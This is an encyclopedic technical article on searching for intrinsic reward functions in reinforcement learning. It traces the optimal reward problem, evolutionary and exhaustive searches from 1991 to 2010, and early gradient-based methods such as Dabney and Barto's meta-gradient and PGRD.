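# Learning intrinsic rewards by meta-gradient, and how it succeeded evolutionary search

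## Reward functions that are searched for instead of given

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a person writes the reward function, the rule that produces this signal, and it restates the task, for example by giving one point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. A smaller line of research uses a second process to find the reward function, by trying out or adjusting many candidates and keeping those that make the learner good at the task. Researchers first did this with simulated evolution and exhaustive search. They began using gradients as well in 2010, and in 2018 they introduced the meta-gradient, the derivative of the task score taken through the learner's own updates. Researchers have kept using the older methods, and it is not obvious how far gradients have replaced them.

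### Agents, returns and the two loops

The learner is an *agent*. At each time step it observes its *environment* (a maze, say, or a game), takes an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a set of probabilities for the actions open to it in each state. Many tasks break up into *episodes*, such as single games, after which the environment starts afresh while the agent keeps what it has learned. The *return* is the reward added up over time. Often a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the return from time t is Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

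Some agents learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. In Q-learning, a simple method of this kind, the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each step it moves one entry a little way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then mostly picks the action with the highest entry, and now and then a random one. Other agents adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network, for example), a *policy gradient* method estimates the change in θ that raises the expected return J(θ) fastest. For an undiscounted return this direction is

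∇J(θ) = 𝔼[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability of the action that the agent took and 𝔼 is an average over many runs. Roughly, the higher the return that followed an action, the more the agent raises that action's probability. The reward enters only through Gₜ, so a different reward function gives a different direction and, after many steps, a different policy.

In the standard set-up, the designer judges the agent by the same reward function that the agent learns from. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, separates these two uses. The designer judges the agent by the *extrinsic reward*, and the agent learns from the *intrinsic reward*. Sorg gives the example of a chess program. The designer cares only about wins, but wins are rare and give the agent little to learn from, so a bonus for taking the opposing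 queen may help it learn even though taking queens isn't the goal.

With two rewards, there are two nested loops of learning. In the *inner loop*, an agent starts fresh and learns from its intrinsic reward until its training ends. All of that experience, usually many episodes, is one *lifetime*. The *outer loop* uses the extrinsic reward the agent collected to change the parameters η of the intrinsic reward function. Some methods make this change only between lifetimes, as evolution does between generations, and others make it while the agent is still learning.

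### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the outer loop's task as an optimisation problem, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), gave the fuller version. Both papers start from animals. Evolution built hunger and curiosity into creatures that then learn for themselves, and what counts in the end is how well a creature does over its life. The score for a whole life is its *fitness*, which plays the part of extrinsic return. The best reward function is then

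r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings. R is the set of reward functions available to it, each of which maps features of the agent's past observations and actions to a number. P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment drawn from it. ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the agent living in M while it learns from r. This process is partly random, so the same agent in the same environment can produce many histories. h is one of these histories, the full record of a lifetime, and F(h) is its fitness. The expectation 𝔼 averages over both environments and histories, and the arg max is the reward function with the highest average fitness.

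The score F(h) does not include the intrinsic reward that the agent collects. A reward function affects F(h) only through the entire learning process and the behaviour that results. Because the formula also depends on the learner, A, the best reward function may differ from one learner to another.

The conventional choice is what Singh and colleagues call the *fitness-based reward*, whose sum over a lifetime equals the lifetime's fitness. If fitness counts offspring, this reward is one at each birth and zero otherwise. As long as R contains this reward, r∗ can never do worse, because r∗ is the best member of R.

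That guarantee covers only the average over the whole distribution, so r∗ may still do worse in a particular environment. It also applies to the true maximum, which practical searches only approximate. A search that scores each candidate on a limited number of simulated lifetimes can also pick one that was just lucky. The practical questions are when the best reward does strictly better and how different it then looks from the task.

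The best reward function for an agent can look very different from the designer's own. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait example, a Q-learner on a grid of 36 squares can eat worms at one spot, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm around some barriers to a second spot and catch a fish worth 1. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched by brute force for the best reward function at each length. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, long enough to learn fishing but too short to benefit from it, the best reward function rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, reversing the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, it punished eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait on the way to the fish. Agents given the designer's reward, even with the best constant added to it, took up fishing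 only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

### Why only limited agents gain

An agent without limits would gain nothing from searching for a different reward function. If it could work out, from any history, the action with the highest expected extrinsic return, it would already do as well as any agent can using the extrinsic reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and Sorg's thesis a year later states it outright, since such an agent is optimal by definition.

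A substitute reward can help a limited agent even if the agent maximises it poorly. Sorg points out that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too, but the substitute only has to steer this agent, given its particular weakness, towards behaviour that scores higher on the task.

Sorg and colleagues tested this on a foraging agent in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The agent sees the worm, learns a model of how its actions change its position, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must plan 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it plans fewer, all actions can look equally worthless, and it picks among them at random. Its reward had two weighted terms, one for eating and one equal to 1 − 1/c, where c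 is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state. The second term is larger for actions the agent has not taken recently in that state.

They searched for the best weights at every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent did not plan, so it acted at random under any reward and gained nothing. At depth 8 or more the extrinsic reward was already enough, so there was no gain either. At the depths in between the gain was large, and at some it was as large as the gain from planning two steps further.

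In a second experiment, the agent could plan to unlimited depth but could perceive the worm only when standing on it. It treated its current observation as the full state of the world, so it forgot which corridors it had just found empty. With the extrinsic reward, it got stuck and ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than an agent that moved at random, which ate one every 167. With the best reward, which weighted neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate one every 9. The best reward made up for most of the missing memory because it included a cruder form of memory, a count of the steps since the agent last took each action in each state.

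These grids suit the argument because the researchers built each one to expose a particular weakness and picked reward features they expected to help. Their fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The agent was a Q-learner with a coarse approximation of the value function. A reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1 beat the usual penalty of one per step at every resolution of the approximation except the coarsest. The researchers again chose the height term themselves, and the search found only its weight.

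A short lifetime is the same kind of limit. Given enough time, Q-learning would in principle reach the best policy for the extrinsic reward, but the fishing agent's lifetime ends first, and its fitness includes all the poor actions it takes while learning.

### Value functions and shaping

A value function and an intrinsic reward function both assign numbers to states and guide the agent, but they come from different sources. The agent learns its value function within one lifetime, as a prediction of future reward, and a new agent has to learn its own. The reward function comes from the outer loop. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis compare this to the distinction in psychology between *primary* rewards, which evolution has built in, and *secondary* rewards, which an animal has learned to associate with primary ones. Children explore soon after birth, before they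 could have learned that exploring leads to food, which suggests that exploration is a primary reward.

An experiment in the 2009 paper shows this division of labour clearly. Food and water lie in two corners of a grid, in different corners for different agents. Only eating raises fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The best reward function penalised thirst, although water has no direct effect on fitness. Agents need water in all of these environments, so that need went into the reward, but each agent had to learn the water's location through its own value function because the location varies.

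Psychologists use "intrinsic" for rewards tied to things like curiosity and play, not for every reward that arises inside the agent. Barto and colleagues note that all reward signals arise inside an animal, even the one for food, which depends on how full the animal is. A reward function found by search can combine bonuses for curiosity or play with a simple reward for eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness.

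Reward shaping is an older way of helping a learner, by adding bonuses for progress. It can go wrong. Sorg recounts the case of a simulated bicycle whose designers paid it for riding towards a goal. Unless they also charged it for riding away, it went round in circles and collected the bonus over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that is safe. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Over a lifetime that begins in s₀ the discounted bonuses add up to

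[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (This needs γ below 1 and potentials that stay within bounds.) The total is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

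This safety is a handicap for a limited agent. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different Q-values, and further experience gradually overwrites starting values. Shaping can therefore help an agent learn sooner a policy that it would have reached anyway. The half-blind forager needs a lasting incentive to keep searching that its faulty model of the world cannot override, and Singh and colleagues observe that no shaping reward can provide one. The optimal reward problem allows potential-based rewards in R but does not require them.

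### What a found reward encodes, and what it costs to find

A reward function found by search is hard to interpret because the best reward depends on the environments, the learner and the length of life. It might reflect knowledge about the world, such as the usefulness of water, or of opening boxes in the best-known experiment of 2010. It might also compensate for a defect in one learning algorithm. In Fish-or-Bait, just raising the rate of random actions changed the lifetime at which the best reward switched from favoring worms to favoring fish.

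There is some early evidence that a reward that compensates for an agent's limitations in one environment can also help in another. Sorg and colleagues found the best reward for an agent in a grid with a dark room, where it could not tell two squares apart, and then used that reward in a grid with a strong fan, which made the agent's model inaccurate in a different way. With this reward, the agent earned 0.078 worms per step in the new grid, compared with 0.081 with the reward found there and 0.034 with the extrinsic reward. In both grids, the reward led the agent to avoid what it could not predict. However, the test covered only one pair of small grids, with the same agent and the same food in each.

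The 2009 experiment with food and water chose four numbers by comparing 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A single lifetime for each candidate comes to 243 million steps, and the researchers also averaged each candidate's fitness over many sampled environments, repeated this for several settings of the learner and kept the best result. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) proposed a definition that counts the computation used in the search. Under *weak mitigation*, some reward function exists that lets a limited agent beat the same agent with the extrinsic reward, however much computation it took to find. Under *strong mitigation*, a designer with a fixed amount of computation must do better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it to search for a policy. They add that a search that takes a lot of computation may still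 be worthwhile if the reward it finds stays in use for long enough.

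## Evolution and exhaustive search over reward functions, 1991 to 2010

### Evaluations inherited in a simulated world

The earliest search of this kind had no fitness formula. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated a world of organisms, some of which could adapt, and those that survived and reproduced passed on their traits. Later authors usually date the algorithm to 1991.

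Each adaptive organism had two neural networks. The action network selected actions, and the evaluation network rated the results to guide the action network's training. Evolution set the starting weights of both. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later study of the same idea, learning changed the action network during the organism's life, while the evaluation network stayed as it was at birth. The fixed evaluation network plays the part of the intrinsic reward, and natural selection is the outer loop.

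Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with only one of the two. But survival is only indirect evidence of a good evaluation network. Once organisms were born able to evade carnivores, they no longer needed to learn how, and their well-adapted action networks apparently shielded poor evaluation networks from selection. Singh and colleagues describe the evolved evaluation network as a secondary reward function, the kind of evaluation that an agent would normally learn for itself.

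The evolutionary problem was fairly easy too. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that the evaluation network received the organism's health and energy as inputs. These two quantities determined which organisms reproduced and which died, so evolution hardly had to discover what mattered. Batali and Grundy kept the two networks but built worlds without such clues. Each world had four actions and sixteen states, which the agent saw as four binary digits. In one world, every action flipped one digit. A state with two 1s added a point of fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracted one, and the other states had no effect. The agent had no information about which digits described its body and which described its surroundings.

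In some of these worlds, populations that learned did better than populations with purely innate behaviour, but not in others. Where evaluation evolved successfully, it was fairly accurate but had systematic distortions, which often made the agents behave better. This was an early sign that a reward function can be useful without being a faithful copy of fitness, which work on the optimal reward problem later made explicit.

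Letting organisms evolve side by side also makes it harder to find a best reward function. *Mimicking Evolution* notes that some agents' behaviour then affects the fitness of others, so the rewards keep evolving with no clear point at which they would settle. The optimal reward problem avoids this by fixing the fitness function and the distribution of environments in advance.

### Two searches that protected the designer's reward

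Elfwing, Uchibe and colleagues (2008), in *Co-evolution of Shaping Rewards and Meta-parameters in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved shaping rewards together with other settings of the learning algorithm for learners with an explicit task. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better candidates in a population. Singh and colleagues call this the study closest to their own. The main difference is that it evolved only shaping rewards, which can speed up learning but cannot give a limited agent a different goal that suits it better.

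In *Finding Intrinsic Rewards by Embodied Evolution and Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) used evolution to supply an intrinsic reward, which the agent learned to maximise while extrinsic rewards constrained what it could learn. Singh and colleagues observe that the method relied on specialised learning algorithms to guarantee that the final policy matched the one implied by the extrinsic reward. This guarantee protects the designer against a bad intrinsic reward, but it also rules out rewards like the one that kept Sorg's short-lived agents from fishing.

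### Boxes, and a reward for opening them

Singh and colleagues dropped these safeguards. They let an ordinary learner maximise whatever reward function it received, and judged that function only by the resulting fitness.

Their best-known experiment takes place in the Boxes world, a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four connected rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, in one of six possible arrangements chosen at random for each agent and fixed for its whole life. The agent can try to move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and then contains food again. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, after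 which it is hungry until it eats again.

The agent was a Q-learner whose table entries all started within 0.001 of zero, with a discount factor of 0.99. It observed its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there was food on its square. The reward function could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so each candidate assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the seven possible combinations. Singh and colleagues used their experience with the Boxes world to choose 54,000 candidates.

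They averaged each candidate's fitness over 200 sampled environments. They also tried several learning rates and rates of random action and kept each candidate's best result, so that no reward function ranked low merely because the learner's settings did not suit it. With lifetimes of 10,000 steps, testing 54,000 candidates for 200 lifetimes each required 108 billion steps for each combination of learner settings.

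In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and every closed box held food. In the step condition, they lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. No behaviour could raise fitness during that first half, so a reward function could help then only by teaching the agent something useful for later. The table below gives the best reward function in each condition alongside the best *fitness-based* reward, which can differ between hungry and satiated states but ignores the boxes.

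| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
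| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so a reward for a half-open box is in effect a reward for opening one. In the constant condition, this reward was 0.1, or 0.2 if the other box was open, while every other hungry state carried a penalty. The reward for a meal was also more than twice as high with both boxes open, so the reward function favoured using both. In the step condition, the reward for opening a box was −0.01, but this still favoured opening because all other hungry states had a reward of −0.05 and a Q-learner's choices depend on relative rewards.

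The agents' behaviour matched these numbers. Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close and ate from it again. In the step condition, agents with the best reward spent the first half, when there was no food, learning where the boxes were and how to open them. According to Singh and colleagues' 2009 report of the same experiment, these agents gained fitness at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards. The fitness-based agents gained fitness slowly at first because they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

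Separately, the small negative rewards for hunger make a Q-learner explore. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 at every step adds up to −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1. An untried action still has a table entry near zero, which is higher, so the agent tries it. The best fitness-based reward already used this effect, but a simpler version gave zero for every hungry state and so lacked it. The best reward overall beat the simpler version by a large margin. Its smaller gain over the fitness-based reward with the penalty is a fairer measure of what the box-related rewards added.

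The experiment shows that rewarding an act with no immediate benefit can raise fitness. It is weaker evidence that a search will find such a reward without the designers' help. Singh and colleagues included the state of the boxes among the reward's inputs partly so that a reward could encourage playing with them. They also picked the closing probability so that, over the distribution of environments, running between the boxes would be a better strategy than waiting at one. The search still had to find a reward that balanced opening boxes with eating. Under some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often than under the best one, but did not take the time to eat.

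### Foraging with a hand-made exploration bonus

The second experiment of 2010 tested whether the idea extended to a different learner and to a reward that depends on the agent's history. The learner was the forager of Sorg and colleagues, which sees only part of its world, in the same three corridors. This world is *non-Markovian* for the agent because its current observation doesn't include which corridor ends it has visited since its last meal, which would be useful to know.

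The agent estimated transition probabilities by counting how often each action had led from one observed state to another. At every step it planned with the resulting model until its value estimates stopped changing. Its reward had the same two weighted terms as before, one for eating and one for actions it had neglected.

Singh and colleagues chose this exploration term by hand, reasoning that an agent unable to see the worm would need to keep searching all its life. They credit Sutton with using a similar feature for the same purpose in 1990. The search set only the two weights. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves this agent's behaviour unchanged, so the search only had to find their ratio and signs, which together give a direction on a circle. The researchers sampled directions more finely where that seemed useful and tested zero weights separately.

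The best weights were in about the same ratio as those Sorg and colleagues found. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, compared with 1.1 for agents with the fitness-based reward. The fitness-based agents failed because their model led them to expect food where they had found it before. The next worm never appears in the same place as the last, so an agent that goes back to wait there stays for the rest of its lifetime without eating.

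Singh and colleagues write that an intrinsic reward for exploration "emerges" in this experiment. Its weight did emerge, since it could have come out as zero or negative, but the researchers supplied the form of the bonus and the insight that this agent needed one. The experiment shows that a bonus can remain useful for a whole lifetime, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually aim to phase out exploration as the agent learns.

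### Reward functions as evolved programs

A list of numbers for every combination of features soon becomes too long to search exhaustively. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead searched over small programs that calculate the reward. Its method, *genetic programming*, works like a genetic algorithm with a population of programs. In each generation, every program serves as the reward function for newly created agents, and the agents' average fitness becomes the program's score. Programs with better scores are more likely to contribute to the next generation, which is formed through recombination and random changes.

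Niekum used PushGP, a genetic programming system for a language called Push. Each Push instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. For example, a program could put the agent's thirst (1 or 0) on the stack, then −0.04, and multiply them, giving a penalty of 0.04 whenever the agent is thirsty. Evolution can add other variables or operations to such a program, and the constants are not limited to a preset list. In principle, PushGP can search over all computable functions.

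Niekum tested it on the 2009 paper's Hungry-Thirsty domain, where a thirsty agent cannot eat. The grid is the same size as in Boxes, and there are twelve ways to place food and water in its corners. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

The best reward function that the exhaustive search of 2009 had found for this world gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. When the agent was not hungry, the function gave a higher reward for being thirsty (1.0) than for not being thirsty (0.5), but Singh and colleagues leave these states out of their analysis of the penalty because they are so rare. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more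 often, but made this so rewarding that it did not eat enough.

Niekum first gave the evolved programs the same two inputs, hunger and thirst. The best program beat the best function from the exhaustive search, which Niekum attributes to the finer choice of values. Adding the agent's two position coordinates made the search space much larger. The four-input search lagged behind the two-input search until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four *distractor* variables, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, slowed evolution relatively little.

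These results suggest that evolution can pick out relevant inputs when nobody has done so beforehand, which exhaustive search could do only with an enormous amount of computation. Niekum does not report how many lifetimes the evolutionary search simulated, so the results do not show that it needed less computation than exhaustive search. He also does not analyse the winning programs, so it is unclear how position helped. Encoding the food's location cannot have helped, since it changed from agent to agent. A program could have used features common to all the arrangements, such as the walls or the fact that food and water always lie in corners.

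In the fuller paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector named three kinds of problem where reward search might be particularly useful: distributions of environments, non-stationary environments (those that change while the agent is learning), and short lifetimes. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the evolved function was added to the usual reward. He also found this use of PushGP close to ordinary genetic programming, because the programs handled only decimal numbers.

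In the unchanging version of Hungry-Thirsty, the improvement was statistically significant but, in Langdon's judgement, slight. It was larger in the non-stationary tests and for short-lived agents. This fits the account of limited agents, since a Q-learner with a short life or a changing world may not have time to learn a good policy from the task reward alone. The step condition of the Boxes experiment is also non-stationary, and Singh and colleagues note that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help there only if its influence lasted until the food appeared.

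### What these rewards encoded

The successful rewards encoded facts that held in every environment the agents might face: food comes from boxes the agent has just opened, thirst prevents eating, and the next worm is in a different place from the last. They encoded each fact by assigning a value to an act or condition that comes before eating.

In *Information, Evolution, and Utility* (2006), which Singh and colleagues quote, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar view of human desires. They argued that a person who fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants. For anyone who understands less, it helps that evolution has also placed value on intermediate acts such as eating and having sex.

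This use of rewards conflicts with basic advice in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which tells designers to use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Otherwise the agent may collect the bonuses and neglect the goal, as the simulated bicycle did when it rode in circles. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for someone who guesses at a reward function, but their results show that a reward function can safely include knowledge about how to succeed if a search has checked its effect on fitness. The check covers only the environments and the learner used in the search. In Boxes, the bonus for opening was harmless because the search had rejected the values that led agents to open boxes without eating.

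The researchers also decided in advance which inputs the reward functions could use. In the experiments of 2009 and 2010, the inputs were hunger and thirst, hunger and the state of two boxes, or hunger and the time since an action, and the search set the numbers attached to them. Niekum loosened this restriction by adding position and irrelevant variables, but still used a handful of hand-defined inputs. None of these searches started from raw observations such as images, where a useful feature like "box half-open" would have to be discovered.

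Singh and colleagues said they wanted to show what kinds of reward function come out best, not to search efficiently, and they expected that later methods could exploit structure in the space of reward functions. Exhaustive search would soon have become impractical. One more yes-or-no feature in Boxes could double the reward function's seven numbers to fourteen, and with the same values to choose from, the 54,000 candidates would become 54,000², or about 2.9 billion. In the same year, Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, instead computed the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function, which gives a direction for changing all the numbers at once.

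## The first gradient methods for reward functions, 2010 to 2016

Dabney and Barto calculated each gradient from the record of a single lifetime. They tested their method on Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, so their results can be compared directly with those of the exhaustive searches by Singh and colleagues.

### Differentiating a lifetime of learning

Their agent learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Instead of the value of the best next action, the version that Dabney and Barto used takes the average value of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it makes the update

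Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(b | s′) Q(s′, b) ]

where r is the intrinsic reward, α is the learning rate and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. The policy is a *softmax*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly the agent prefers the action with the highest value. These probabilities change smoothly with the table entries, so they have a derivative. The Q-learner of the earlier experiments mostly took the action with the highest entry, and its behaviour jumped whenever two entries changed places.

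Dabney and Barto kept a second table, f, which follows the same update rule with the fitness gained at each step in place of r. This table measures how well the agent's policy serves fitness, and the agent never uses it to choose actions. They maximised ρ, the sum of all the entries of f at the end of the lifetime. They argue that raising ρ also raises total fitness, and that ρ gives a stronger signal because the fitness gained at a single step usually depends on the state and very little on the action.

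The effect of a reward on ρ passes through several stages. Suppose one entry of the reward table goes up slightly. Each time the agent makes that transition, the Q-value of the action goes up too. The agent then picks the action more often, and later updates also pass some of the increase on to the states that lead there. The new action probabilities change what the agent adds to f, and so they change ρ. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along each of these paths and adds the paths together:

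∂ρ/∂r(s, a, s′) = Σₜ [∂ρ/∂Qₜ(s, a)] · [∂Qₜ(s, a)/∂r(s, a, s′)]

The right-hand factor is easy to calculate. It is zero unless the agent took action a in state s at step t, in which case it is α times a correction for how often the agent visited each state. The left-hand factor is harder because a Q-value at step t influences every later update. The calculation therefore starts at the last step of the lifetime and works back to the first, as *backpropagation through time* does for neural networks with memory. Dabney and Barto then moved the reward table slightly along the gradient and started the next lifetime with a new agent.

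This is already a meta-gradient, although the name came later and the learner is a table, not a neural network. An ordinary policy gradient would not have been enough, since the reward keeps changing the policy throughout the lifetime. Dabney and Barto suggested, but did not test, two variants that would need less computation. One passes the gradient back through only the last K steps, and the other updates the reward during the lifetime, as soon as the agent gains some fitness.

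### Results on tasks with known answers

Dabney and Barto began with a simpler task, in which the agent had to reach a fixed goal in a grid of three rooms. They started from random negative rewards, and after 25 rounds of gradient ascent the reward function did as well as a shaping reward based on the optimal value function, which took a separate run of 200,000 steps to calculate. They also tried using the optimal value function itself as the reward. This did worse than the initial random negative rewards, apparently because the agent found a loop of well-rewarded states and stayed there instead of going to the goal.

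On Boxes, they ran gradient ascent for 30 lifetimes and compared the learned reward with other reward functions in 30 randomly chosen environments. Its total fitness was 13,833, against 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple hand-made reward. These totals appear to be sums over the 30 evaluation lifetimes, which would mean about 461, 446 and 395 meals per lifetime.

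The learned reward beat exhaustive search by only about 3 per cent, and its results varied more from one environment to another. Agents trained on it gained fitness faster at first, but late in life they ate less often than agents with either of the other two rewards. Dabney and Barto explain that gradient ascent had tuned the reward to some arrangements of the boxes at the expense of others. Because they measured total fitness, eating early in the favoured arrangements made up for learning little in the rest.

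The reward from the exhaustive search was also at a disadvantage, because Singh and colleagues had chosen it for a Q-learner and Dabney and Barto used it with a SARSA agent with a softmax policy. An exhaustive search for the SARSA agent might well have closed the 3 per cent gap. The result supports the claim that gradient ascent can match exhaustive search on Boxes, but not that it finds better rewards.

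Hungry-Thirsty was harder. Gradient ascent needed more than 100 lifetimes there, and the reward function it found performed slightly worse than both the hand-made reward and the one from the exhaustive search. The whole run still took minutes, not hours. Generating the lifetimes took nearly half of that time, so calculating the gradient roughly doubled the computing time per lifetime.

### Thirty lifetimes against 54,000 candidates

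Gradient ascent took far less computation on Boxes than the search by Singh and colleagues, which tested 54,000 reward functions. At 200 lifetimes each, that comes to 10.8 million lifetimes for every setting of the learner. Gradient ascent used 30, so the search used 360,000 times as many. If each gradient lifetime takes twice as much computation, the ratio is still about 180,000.

Much of this gap arises because Singh and colleagues did not design their search for speed. Besides finding the best reward function, the search gave information that one run of gradient ascent could not have given. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, it showed how fitness rose and fell with the size of the thirst penalty.

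A search without gradients could also have used far fewer lifetimes by testing every candidate on one lifetime and repeating only the promising ones. That would have cut the total to a little over 54,000 lifetimes, still about 1,800 times the 30 that gradient ascent used. Niekum's method of evolving programs would have been an even better comparison, but Dabney and Barto did not run it. They say their own method is much faster than genetic algorithms but give no timings for one. Their count of 30 lifetimes also leaves out any earlier runs they needed to choose step sizes and other settings.

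### Where the gradient failed

Dabney and Barto reported that their gradients tended to vanish or blow up, a familiar problem with backpropagation through time. Gradients can vanish because each SARSA update of a table entry multiplies the influence of its old value by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty updates leave about half a per cent of that influence. Gradients can blow up at a low temperature because a tiny change in a Q-value can greatly change the agent's choices, and repeated effects of this kind can multiply. Dabney and Barto suggested borrowing from long short-term memory, a neural network design that copes with the same problem. Later research examined these instabilities in much more detail.

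They also found local optima, reward functions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. Local optima became more common as the tasks became more complex.

A lifetime with zero fitness gave no gradient. This happened often in Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent with random rewards is unlikely to eat in a reasonable time. In these cases, Dabney and Barto took a random step that mostly lowered the rewards for the actions the agent had repeated most often, and they made these steps smaller each time. Their method therefore relied on some random search to get started. Evolutionary search has the same problem, since it cannot rank candidates that all score zero, but a large population is more likely to include an agent that eats.

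### A disagreement about the boxes

Dabney and Barto also disagreed with the 2009 paper, which Barto had co-written, about the best policy in Boxes. In that paper, Singh and colleagues held that running between the boxes is better than staying at one. Dabney and Barto concluded that staying is best, which would also make Boxes easier to learn than Hungry-Thirsty.

They calculated the probability that an open box closes before the agent can walk to the other one. For boxes d steps apart, it is 1 − 0.9ᵈ. They put the average over all arrangements at 0.684, although the distances they list give about 0.573. They concluded that staying is better because the average is above one half, which is true of either figure.

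But an agent's fitness depends on how many meals it eats over its whole life, and whichever of waiting or walking is more often quicker on a single occasion need not yield more meals. An open box has a 52 per cent chance of closing within 7 steps, but the average wait is 10 steps because some waits are very long. The average walk, from the same list of distances, is about 8.7 steps. That favours walking, except that the agent may find the other box still open from its last visit. Neither argument settles which is better, and the answer probably depends on the distance between the boxes, which is 5 steps in some environments and 15 in others.

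### Reward parameters as policy parameters

A second gradient method from 2010 avoided the long chain of updates by using a different kind of agent. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis considered agents that, like their earlier forager, use a model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Given the model and the planning depth, the reward function determines what the agent will do. The reward function's parameters η therefore act as policy parameters, and a policy gradient can adjust them. They called the algorithm PGRD, for *policy gradient for reward design*.

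From the current observation o, the agent calculates the value of each action a by planning d steps ahead:

Q_d(o, a) = r(o, a; η) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

T(o′ | o, a) is the probability, according to the model, that o′ comes next, and Q₀ is simply the reward. To see how Q_d changes with η, the agent uses almost the same calculation:

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇r(o, a; η) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b∗)

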